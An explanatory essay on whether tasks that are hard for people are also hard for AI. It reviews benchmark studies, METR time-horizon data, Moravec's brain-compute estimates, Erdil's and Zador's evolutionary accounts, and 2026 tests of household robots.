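Human ratings of difficulty were a poor guide to where a model would succeed every time. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The only safe range was science questions up to medium difficulty, where GPT-4's results were nearly perfect.

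These results no longer describe current AI, because the models date from 2020 to 2023 and Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason before answering. The lowest difficulty levels were also not trivial, since people expected that an average person would fail 18% of the time when asked to rearrange "efe" into a word.

Later work supports the finding but makes the problem look smaller. The 2025 paper *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reports that faulty questions or wrong reference answers caused many of the recorded errors on simple benchmarks, in some cases about 90% of them. Even on the corrected benchmarks, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every one. GPT-6.2 Astra's nearly perfect score on the symbolic tasks in Humanity's First Exam suggests that AI may now be able to do some simple text tasks with almost no errors.

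Studies that compare individual questions give mixed results:

- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from 10,000 players for each *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle about forming words from a few letters. Human difficulty and the models' rate of misses had rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42.
- *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human answers were right. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three were wrong and 47% of those on which all three were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human answers had missed.
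- *AraLingBench* (2025) tested models on questions about Arabic that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. The median scores were 58%, 50% and 54%.
- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from which models got them right. In most of the collections of questions it examined, this had little or no positive correlation with human-based measures of difficulty.

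Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured human difficulty. The Spelling Bee and Dutch studies used people's actual answers and found that questions that were harder for people tended to be harder for AI. A label of "hard" is someone's judgment, which may be a poor guide to how many people would get the question wrong.

Models that reason before answering tend to write more on problems that take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes an earlier study of seven reasoning tasks, in which correlations between the length of a model's reasoning and people's response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested the same idea on problems that require choosing the best explanation. The correlation remained highly significant for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B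 after controlling for the extra time it takes to read longer questions.

This finding concerns effort rather than success, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) cautions that the length of the written reasoning is only a coarse measure of how much computation a model does. The finding also doesn't mean that models can tell what people will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' guesses about the difficulty of exam questions agreed more with each other than with students' results.

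### Time as a measure of difficulty

The time a task takes a person is a convenient measure of difficulty because it applies to very different kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organization, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four names, took a professional three seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took eight hours. Human time, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about four fifths of the variation in AI models' average success rate across tasks.

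This is strong evidence that software tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for AI. But the tasks had clear goals and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Tasks that took people equally long still varied widely in how hard they were for models.

The relationship is less regular elsewhere. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the time people needed to solve a problem strongly predicted AI success on a set of competitive programming problems. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it predicted the results of a weak model but barely those of a strong one, which did almost as well on questions that took people a long time as on quick ones. METR left benchmarks out of its main analysis if human time had too little effect on AI success, so its charts of progress cover the areas where the relationship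 is strongest.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used a much broader sample in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do and wrote up to two realistic examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits.

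The models succeeded 60% of the time on average. For a task that takes a person ten times as long, the predicted rate was only about 6.6 points lower. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the slope in METR's software data is four times as steep, so the same increase in task time would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

They tested whether METR's shortest tasks or errors in the reported times could explain the difference. Leaving out those tasks barely changed the slope of METR's data, and the errors would have to be implausibly large. They think the kind of work matters more, since METR's tasks usually have a definite solution and much office work does not. An office task may also take a person longer without being harder, because there is more to read and type.

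Even within this sample, the relationship varied by occupation. Longer tasks were measurably harder for AI in 11 of the 22 groups, including engineering, management and computing. Task length had no clear effect in the other 11, including law and most health care work.

The sample is closer to what Narayanan asks for than a collection of model failures is, but two selection rules removed work that is probably hard for AI. The researchers kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut completion time by at least 10%, and each example had to contain all the information needed to do the task.

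### How both patterns can hold at once

Difficulty can rise together within each type of task and still reverse between types. In this invented example, people and a model try short, medium and long sums, and then count the objects in pictures that contain few, several or many:

| Task | People's errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short sum | 10% | 1% |
| Medium sum | 20% | 2% |
| Long sum | 30% | 3% |
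| Few objects | 1% | 10% |
| Several objects | 2% | 20% |
| Many objects | 3% | 30% |

Within the sums, and within the pictures, the order of difficulty is the same for people and the model, so the rank correlation is 1. Across all six rows it is −0.54, because people do worse on every sum than on any picture, and the model does the opposite.

A simple way to describe this is to split the difficulty of a task *i* of type *t* into two parts:

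$$\text{difficulty for people} = p_t + s_i \qquad\qquad \text{difficulty for AI} = m_t + s_i$$

The shared part, $s_i$, covers anything that gives both people and models more chances to make a mistake, such as extra digits or objects. The other part is how hard the whole type is for people ($p_t$) or for the model ($m_t$). It depends on how each acquired the skill, so there is no reason for the types to have the same order of difficulty for both.

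In March 2025, METR measured the "time horizon" of the best models, which is how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. At that ratio, a model that could do half of the programming tasks that take a person 100 minutes would do half of the computer-use tasks that take a person between one and two and a half minutes. In one of the computer-use benchmarks, three quarters of the failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, and people have very little trouble clicking accurately.

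A single scale of difficulty therefore leaves out too much. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions on 18 separate scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and volume of work. Its ratings agreed well with those of a small group of people. The failure rates of 15 language models rose along an S-shaped curve as the demands increased.

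Measuring reasoning and knowledge demands separately can explain results that look odd on a single scale of difficulty. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on a set of olympiad-style maths problems and 59% on GPQA, although GPQA requires less reasoning. GPQA also requires more scientific knowledge, which small models tend to lack.

The ratings were also better than the rival methods in the study at predicting which new questions a model would get right, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. However, all 18 scales describe text tasks, so they do not cover tasks with images, where the best models now make most of their elementary mistakes.

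## Can evolution and computing cost explain the pattern?

Evolution and the amount of computation a task needs explain part of the pattern. Seeing takes far more computation than playing checkers or doing algebra, which helps to explain why machines learned to see so late. Evolution gives a plausible reason why people see and walk without effort. But neither explains why a language model that could solve complex maths problems in 2024 wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Comparing decimals is a recent human skill, and it takes a computer almost no computation.

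Moravec made both arguments, often in the same passage, but they lead to different forecasts. If perception is hard for machines because it takes a lot of computing, machines will be able to do it well once hardware is cheap enough, and a forecaster can estimate when. If it is hard because evolution refined it over hundreds of millions of years, cheap hardware may not be enough, because engineers would also have to work out the methods that evolution produced.

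### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec set out the computing argument in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), while he was a student at Stanford. He estimated that the human visual system performs a simple operation, such as detecting edges, on a million-point image 10,000 times a second. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, would have needed 160 seconds to do this once, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match that rate. He blamed this gap for much of the field's disappointing progress and thought that electronics could close it in a decade.

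John McCarthy, who founded the laboratory, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of the day could reach it if someone programmed them well enough.

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood what it did and vision programs could do something similar. The fullest version is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

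$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that ratio to get 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

He had arrived at lower figures before. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his own account of how his forecasts changed, gives three main versions:

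| When | Operations per second for the whole brain | Hardware he expected to provide them |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, after ten years and a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Between the second and third versions, he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That raised the estimate tenfold. The predicted date hardly changed, because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

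The retina is a doubtful yardstick for the rest of the brain, as Anders Sandberg argued in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). He noted that it is thin, highly optimised and unusually regular, and his own rough count of signals in the cortex was 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the retina's peculiarities could make his estimate too high as easily as too low.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reviewed the question after consulting more than 30 experts. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, since it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output may need 10,000 to 100,000 times as many operations as he allowed, though they may be inefficient. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would more likely than not be enough for everything the brain does,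 given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Moravec's figure is therefore plausible, but the estimates remain uncertain by many powers of ten.

### The rising water

Moravec used the estimate to explain why AI had made so little progress with perception. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times as powerful. AI researchers got almost none of this increase, because they bought ever cheaper machines, which stayed at about a million instructions per second. He estimated that this matched the brainpower of an insect and was enough for a machine to follow a white line, but that following a road took 100 times as much. In 1998, the power available to individual AI programs reached 500 million instructions per second, and machines were already reading print, transcribing speech and driving long distances.

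He compared growing computer power to water flooding a "landscape of human competence", where height shows how good people are at each skill. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are among the high peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had now reached the foothills. At that rate, he wrote, it would cover the peaks within another half century.

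Moravec's picture gets the early order right, but it has a single water level, so a machine that can do one task should also be able to do every task lower in the landscape. Jagged intelligence consists of exceptions to that rule, such as a language model that solves olympiad problems but fails at a problem involving two decimals. Moravec could fairly have answered that calculators mastered arithmetic long ago, because his picture describes what computers as a whole can do. A language model, however, has to learn arithmetic from examples, like everything else it does.

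Computers have not matched the hardest-to-automate human abilities all at once either. Moravec expected machines that could talk intelligently about any subject to arrive when computers had matched all of these abilities, but chatbots that can discuss most subjects came well before robots that can do the housework.

### Did cheap hardware bring perception?

The hardware came roughly on time. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. That was ten times the price Moravec had in mind, but ten years before his deadline. (His instructions and these arithmetic operations are not quite the same unit.)

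Moravec's predicted dates for robots were much too early. In 1991, he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, with household uses such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals.

Image recognition is the best case for his argument. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* recounts that computer vision was once a standard example of a problem that was easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, object recognition improved sharply thanks to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Most of the ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s. Narayanan writes that the improvement took so long because it needed graphics processors, which researchers had only just begun to use for AI.

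This supports Moravec against McCarthy, since the main ideas had existed for decades but needed more computing power. Moravec did not identify those ideas, though. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" that produced simple demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems. By 1998 he expected all kinds of learning to matter more as computers grew more powerful, but he still thought other designs would suit robots better than neural nets.

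Moravec's calculation also covers only the computing needed to run a finished vision system, not the computing needed to train one. By Carlsmith's figure, an efficient network needs about a billion operations to sort one photograph into one of 1,000 categories. At one instruction per operation, the AI computers of 1998 could have done that in about two seconds. But nobody had such a network, because training one takes far more computing than running it. Moravec did foresee large computers at the factory that would train robots' programs, but his forecast date was for the cheap machine in the robot.

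Robin Hanson had raised a related problem in the 1998 discussion. He said that progress had tracked hardware in chess, speech and image analysis, but that other researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by processing speed. Those researchers worked on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson asked why faster chips would help there. Moravec replied that intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as processing power, but he still held that computing power set the pace for AI under the conditions of the time.

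Training has since weakened Hanson's distinction, because it turns computation into knowledge. But training also needs data, which do not get cheaper as fast as chips do. Hardware improvements could therefore determine how quickly AI gains skills that have plenty of recorded examples, but matter much less for other skills.

In computer vision, systems with more computing power kept outperforming others after 2012. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, excerpts an essay by Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks. In early 2021, a simple system with far more pretraining beat them, which left Albanie in shock. The blog's author is less convinced and thinks that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. The results of Humanity's First Exam give some support to this view, since even models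 with enormous computing power made most of their mistakes on pictures.

### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's evolutionary argument starts from how long ago different skills evolved. In *Mind Children* he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" about the world. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old." He argued that people had not mastered it, and that it seemed difficult only because they were bad at it.

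The later essay *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) describes why calculation is hard work for people. A clerk recognises written digits with abilities that once identified berries, and moves a pencil with abilities that once handled hunting sticks. A gatherer can drop a berry without harm, but one missed digit ruins a sum. The clerk also has to ignore the smell of the ink, noise down the hall and family worries, although our ancestors had good reason to monitor such things. A few cogwheels can add more reliably because they do nothing else.

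Moravec estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion instructions per second at the things it does well, but less than one per second at general-purpose calculation. A machine with very little computing power can therefore beat people at arithmetic, while one that matches their eyesight needs close to the full capacity of the brain. He cites evolution to explain why the brain uses its capacity so well for seeing, and his computing estimate to show how much power a machine needs to catch up.

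The argument also explains why people misjudge difficulty. Almost everyone can see and walk, as can most animals, so people rarely admire these skills. They admire good chess because few people can play it. This part of the argument does not depend on how people acquired a skill, so it would hold even if they learned to see mostly through practice in childhood.

### Erdil's revision

In December 2024, Erdil accepted the core of the evolutionary argument but found it incomplete. He pointed out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do, so age alone doesn't make a skill hard to reproduce. His revision begins with the amount of computing a brain does over its life.

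The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. If one firing is worth about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs

$$10^{14} \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{16} \text{ operations per second.}$$

This is about the computing power of an H100, a leading AI chip of the time. Thirty years is roughly a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) seconds, so a person's brain performs 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations by age 30. Carlsmith's preferred range for the brain's signalling and learning, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, would widen the total to between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>.

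Erdil then asked how much of what the brain contains could have come from evolution. Whatever evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. He put the genome's size at 400 MB, but this is too low. Each pair carries two bits because there are four possible bases at each position, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. *Lost in translation*, a paper on the same mismatch, also gives about 6 billion bits.

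The correction nearly doubles the genome and makes no difference to the argument, because the brain's wiring would take up vastly more space under any of the usual assumptions:

| Assumption about the brain's 100 trillion synapses | Information needed | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| One bit for each synapse (*Lost in translation*) | 10<sup>14</sup> bits | About 17,000 |
| One byte for the strength of each synapse (Erdil) | 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits | About 130,000 |
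| 37 bits to say which neuron each synapse connects to (Zador) | 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits | About 620,000 |

The last row comes from *A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019). All three rows overestimate the genome's capacity to describe the brain, because the genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

So the genome cannot list the connections of an adult brain. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's layout, its rules for learning and some basic instincts, rather than setting each connection as developers do when they train a neural network. Experience then filled in the rest. Moravec had already written in 1998 that an insect's genome is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons but a human's is not.

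If evolution mainly produced a way of learning, the brain's advantage should be in how well it learns from a given amount of computing and data. Erdil judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computing as a brain and much more data. They were still worse at many things, so the brain must have better algorithms for those things. Its algorithms are not necessarily better for everything, since even a mid-sized language model could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them, which no person can do.

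In his view, the brain's best algorithms serve skills that are old enough for natural selection to have had time to work on them, and where being better made a real difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it is of little use when other members of the species are bad at it, so selection for it was weak. Human reasoning is valuable but too new.

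This step departs from Moravec's computing argument. Moravec expected machines to catch up in perception when they had as much computing power as a brain. Erdil estimates that they had reached that level, so he has to explain why they still had not caught up.

### Why some hard skills look easy

Erdil also proposed using how much people vary in a skill to tell whether evolution has refined it, because strong selection tends to leave people with similar abilities. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's for genetic reasons, but he thought that one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, so they call mathematics hard and don't think of digestion as a skill.

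He turned this into a rule for forecasting. The larger the gap between a typical person and the best people after the same amount of practice, the earlier he expected AI to automate the task. He offered the rule as one signal among many and said that it doesn't always work well.

A skill's age and how much people vary in it lead to opposite predictions about language. Erdil counts language as a recent skill, so it should have been fairly easy for machines, which would explain why fluent chatbots came before capable robots. But nearly everyone learns to hold a conversation, and people differ less in that than in mathematics or chess, so by this measure it should have been hard. Moravec did put language on his 1978 list of the things computers did worst. The enormous amount of recorded text is a simpler explanation for why chatbots came first. Erdil's account allows for it, since he also expects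 earlier automation where AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

Many of the best-known failures don't fit the evolutionary explanation. The language models of 2024 made mistakes with spelling and decimal notation, which people have to be taught. Spelling is only a few thousand years old and decimal notation is younger still, so natural selection can have had little effect on either skill. Miscounting partly hidden objects in a picture, the typical error of late 2026, fits the explanation much better, because animals have had to pick objects out of clutter for as long as they have had eyes.

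### How much do animals know at birth?

Zador gives evolution a larger role than Erdil does. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice of different species dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. Learning during life cannot explain these abilities. Even human children, who have years to learn, get by with little instruction. One AI system for answering questions about images trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many.

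Zador describes evolution and learning as nested loops. Evolution is the slow outer loop, which draws on the lives of quadrillions of animals and stores its results in the genome as rules for wiring a brain. Learning is the fast inner loop, which lasts one lifetime. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both. On this view, comparing a model's training data with what one child sees is misleading, because the child starts with the results of evolution.

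Erdil and Zador agree that the genome holds rules rather than a list of connections, but they differ over how much specific skill those rules can carry. Experiments by Zador's group suggest that it could be a good deal. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2022), Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a much smaller network to generate the first network's connections, as a genome might. The smaller network stored only about 2,000 numbers, yet the digit reader it generated was right 94% of the time before any training of its own. Full training gave 98%, and guessing would have given 10%.

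| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections, but it could still encode a large stock of inborn skill. The experiments are a long way from a brain, though, because they compressed small networks by a factor of up to about a thousand, and the human genome would need at least 17 times more compression. The head start on the photographs also only raised the level at which the network began and didn't make it learn that task any faster.

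Zador argued from the evolutionary record that language and reason might be relatively easy to add once a machine had the abilities of a mouse. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and their brains seem to use no fundamental principles that a mouse's brain lacks. In 2019 he thought that AI was far from matching a mouse and that larger versions of existing methods would not get it there. Developers have since produced language and reasoning with neural networks, without first building a machine that could forage or build a nest, so these abilities turned out to be easier than he expected.

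### Can reasoning do without the older skills?

Narayanan disputes the evolutionary argument's separation of reasoning from other abilities. Moravec himself wrote that reasoning works only because much older knowledge supports it. Narayanan suggests that "abstract" reasoning may be impossible to learn without that support. If so, we can't judge how hard reasoning is to build from how recently it evolved, because a machine would need the older knowledge too.

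Narayanan points to the programs that had impressed Moravec. STRIPS, a system from the 1970s, could plan how to stack blocks when it had a complete description of the blocks and the rules. Such programs failed on real problems, where nobody can write down all the rules in advance. They were good at reasoning in closed domains such as chess, and Moravec took this as evidence about reasoning in general. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which people usually list among the things that are easy for humans and hard for AI. In January 2026, Narayanan called open-ended reasoning that could replace human experts in law or science "still very much unsolved."

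A mathematical result from 2026 is evidence against part of this. In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The model did very advanced abstract reasoning, although Anthropic's models still made many elementary mistakes about pictures, so strong reasoning evidently does not require human-level vision. But the model had learned from text by people who can see and move, and it may have picked up some of the older knowledge indirectly. Mathematics is also a closed domain in Narayanan's sense, because its rules are explicit and a computer can check a proof. The result therefore does not refute his claim about law and most of science.

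### Erdil's predictions in late 2026

Erdil's account produced an order of automation, which makes it possible to check. He expected AI to take over four kinds of work relatively early:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- parts of high-level management, where he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them

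He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it takes dexterity. He did not include teachers and pharmacists, who also work in person, because their jobs make few demands on perception or movement.

Two years later, mathematics and programming were clearly ahead. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 88% of the code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

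AI models were weaker at research as a whole than at mathematics. Epoch AI, where Erdil used to work, tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings. This doesn't contradict Erdil, who had limited his prediction to the abstract reasoning in research, but it shows that the prediction left out much of the job.

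The order was broadly right for the work that is easiest to measure. That is only weak support for evolution as the cause, because Erdil used two criteria, how much selection a skill has faced and how much data there is to train on. Programming scores well on both. Cases where the two disagree are more informative:

| | Many examples or automatic checks | Few examples and no automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
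| **Old skills** | Recognising objects in photographs: rapid progress from 2012 | Repairing pipes and engines: still human work |
| **Recent skills** | Mathematics and programming: rapid progress by 2026 | Judging what matters in a research project: still weak in 2026 |

In both rows, the skills with more data or better feedback advanced first. If the age of a skill were the main cause, AI should have learned to judge a research project before it learned to recognise a cat. Narayanan objects to the paradox's use of hand-picked examples, and these four are also hand-picked, so they can't settle how much each cause contributes. Age may still matter within the first column. Photographs are about as plentiful as any kind of training data, yet the best models of late 2026 still made more elementary mistakes with pictures than with sums.

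## Does the paradox still hold for robots?

The paradox still holds for robots' hands, but much less for their legs and wheels. Humanoid robots can run, and driverless cars carry paying passengers. But in a September 2026 test in 30 unfamiliar homes, a humanoid robot completed only 56% of its attempts to make a bed, fold a towel or put away toys. By then, language models had been solving olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level for more than a year.

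Moravec's exact comparison has become harder to apply. He used the perception and mobility of a one-year-old as his standard, and one-year-olds are unsteady on their feet and can't make beds. A robot that walks into an unfamiliar bedroom and makes the bed two times out of three has surpassed them in some respects. It is still far less capable than an adult, even though the best AI systems are better at mathematics than nearly every adult.

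### Why handling objects is hard to learn

A language model picks each token from a fixed list, and the problem stays the same while it works. A robot has to control dozens of joints, each of which can take any position within its range. It must correct them many times a second because the situation can change while it moves, as when a cup starts to slip from its grip.

Physical contact makes a robot's task harder. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, that a robot can be 10 cm off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Once it touches the glass, it also has to apply the right force. Cloth and cables are even harder to handle because they change shape as the robot moves them.

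Mistakes also have worse consequences for robots. A model can abandon a bad line of algebra and start again, but a robot can't restore a broken plate or a cooked egg. Robots also have to practise in real time, on hardware that wears out, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace physical practice.

Finally, there is no collection of movement data comparable to the text on the internet. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the US robotics company Physical Intelligence, observes that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan. People already know how to do it but can't put it into words. Moravec saw the problem in 1991, when he wrote that a robot entering a new room would need a great deal of knowledge it could not get by looking, such as how hard to turn a tap.

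### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from text and pictures on the web, so it can recognise a towel before it controls a robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes one example, π0.7, which combines a four-billion-parameter Google language model with an 860-million-parameter network that generates the movements.

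People then operate robots by remote control while the system records what the cameras see, the positions of the joints and the operator's commands. From these demonstrations, the model learns to predict what the operator did next:

$$(\text{images}_t,\ \text{joint positions}_t,\ \text{instruction}) \;\rightarrow\; (a_{t+1}, a_{t+2}, \dots, a_{t+H})$$

Each *a* is a small movement, and *H* is the number of movements the model predicts at once. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images and repeats the process.

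A robot trained by imitation can make a small error that puts it in a position no operator ever recorded, so it has no example of how to recover. Recordings of clumsy attempts can help, but a model that simply copies them will be clumsy. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) therefore describes labeling each recording with its speed and quality, then asking the model for fast, good work when it is used.

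Every hour of demonstration requires a robot and a trained operator, so companies look for cheaper data. The start-up Sunday has volunteers do chores in a sensor glove that costs about $200 and closely matches its robot's hand. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, collects recordings of people doing everyday activities. According to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), more than 90,000 people contribute each week, and together they add about 35 minutes of experience every second.

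### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Figure used this collection, called Index, to train Helix 2.5, the model in the September test. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no training data in them. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere, with different toys, towels and bedding.

Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials in a blind evaluation of household chores, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). In each trial, the robot had to put away all of 13 to 15 toys, fold a towel and place it in a basket, or pull the pillows and covers to the top third of a bed and leave them flat, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report. It got no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

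In *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, Hart (2026) gives success rates of 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys. A robot can have a low success rate for tidying even if it rarely fails with any single toy. If it had to put away 14 toys, with the same independent chance of success on each, a 40% success rate for the whole job would mean a 94% success rate per toy. To finish the job 90% of the time, it would need to succeed with more than 99% of toys.

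Sunday reported a much more reliable robot for a single chore, folding laundry. In autumn 2026, it placed Memo, a wheeled robot, in 20 homes that volunteered through its waiting list. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that over several weeks, Memo did 121 folding jobs with 1,860 items, had no hardware failures, and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time.

That last figure measures how rarely people took over, not how many shirts were folded properly. In July, Sunday had claimed a folding success rate of more than 99% in unfamiliar homes. Even if both figures are right, they cover only laundry, so we can't tell from them whether Memo could make a bed.

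### Outside tests and a standard benchmark

Figure and Sunday tested their own products. Researchers testing models that anyone can download have generally found them less capable. *HEIR* (2026) and *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) used real robots, while *VP-VLA* (2026) used RoboCasa-GR1, a standard benchmark that simulates a humanoid robot working at a kitchen table.

| Test | Tasks | Trials | Success rate |
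|---|---|---|---|
| *HEIR* | 20 tasks of picking up an object and placing it | 60 for each of three models | 37%, 60% and 68% |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | 8 tasks in conditions unlike those in training | 120 | 27% |
| *VP-VLA* | 24 simulated kitchen tasks | 1,200 | 54% (best model) |

The *HEIR* figures are for models that received extra training for the project. Without it, the models failed so badly in household scenes that the researchers saw no point in scoring them. The model that scored 37% was π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025 as able to work in homes that were new to it.

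In *VLA-REPLICA*, the robot put bread on a plate in 11 of 15 trials. It succeeded in only 6 of 60 trials on the four tasks that involved a number, such as pressing a button a set number of times, compared with 26 of 60 on the other four. Language models can easily count to three. The robot may have failed because many robot models act only on the current image and keep no record of how many times they have already pressed the button.

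The RoboCasa-GR1 benchmark is simulated, so worn hardware can't explain a robot's failures. It also comes with 24,000 recorded examples, or about 1,000 per task, which makes a lack of training data a less likely explanation. The best of the six models that *VP-VLA* compares still failed nearly half the time.

### Demonstrations and hidden help

A video of a robot doing a chore shows that the robot can do it, but doesn't show how often it succeeds. Tony Zhao, chief executive of the robotics startup Sunday, made this complaint about the whole industry in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Viewers usually can't tell how many attempts the robot needed or under what conditions it worked.

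A video of a robot doing a task doesn't show how often it succeeds. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday challenges, including using a key, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence posted videos of its robots doing most of them. It also reported that the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, after the company had collected up to nine hours of new data for most tasks.

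Some demonstrations don't include such a figure. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Astra directed a humanoid robot around a kitchen it had never seen. The robot cleared away cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view when it received the request. This is good evidence that a general AI model can plan a chore and use ready-made skills for walking and grasping, but not that it can do so reliably.

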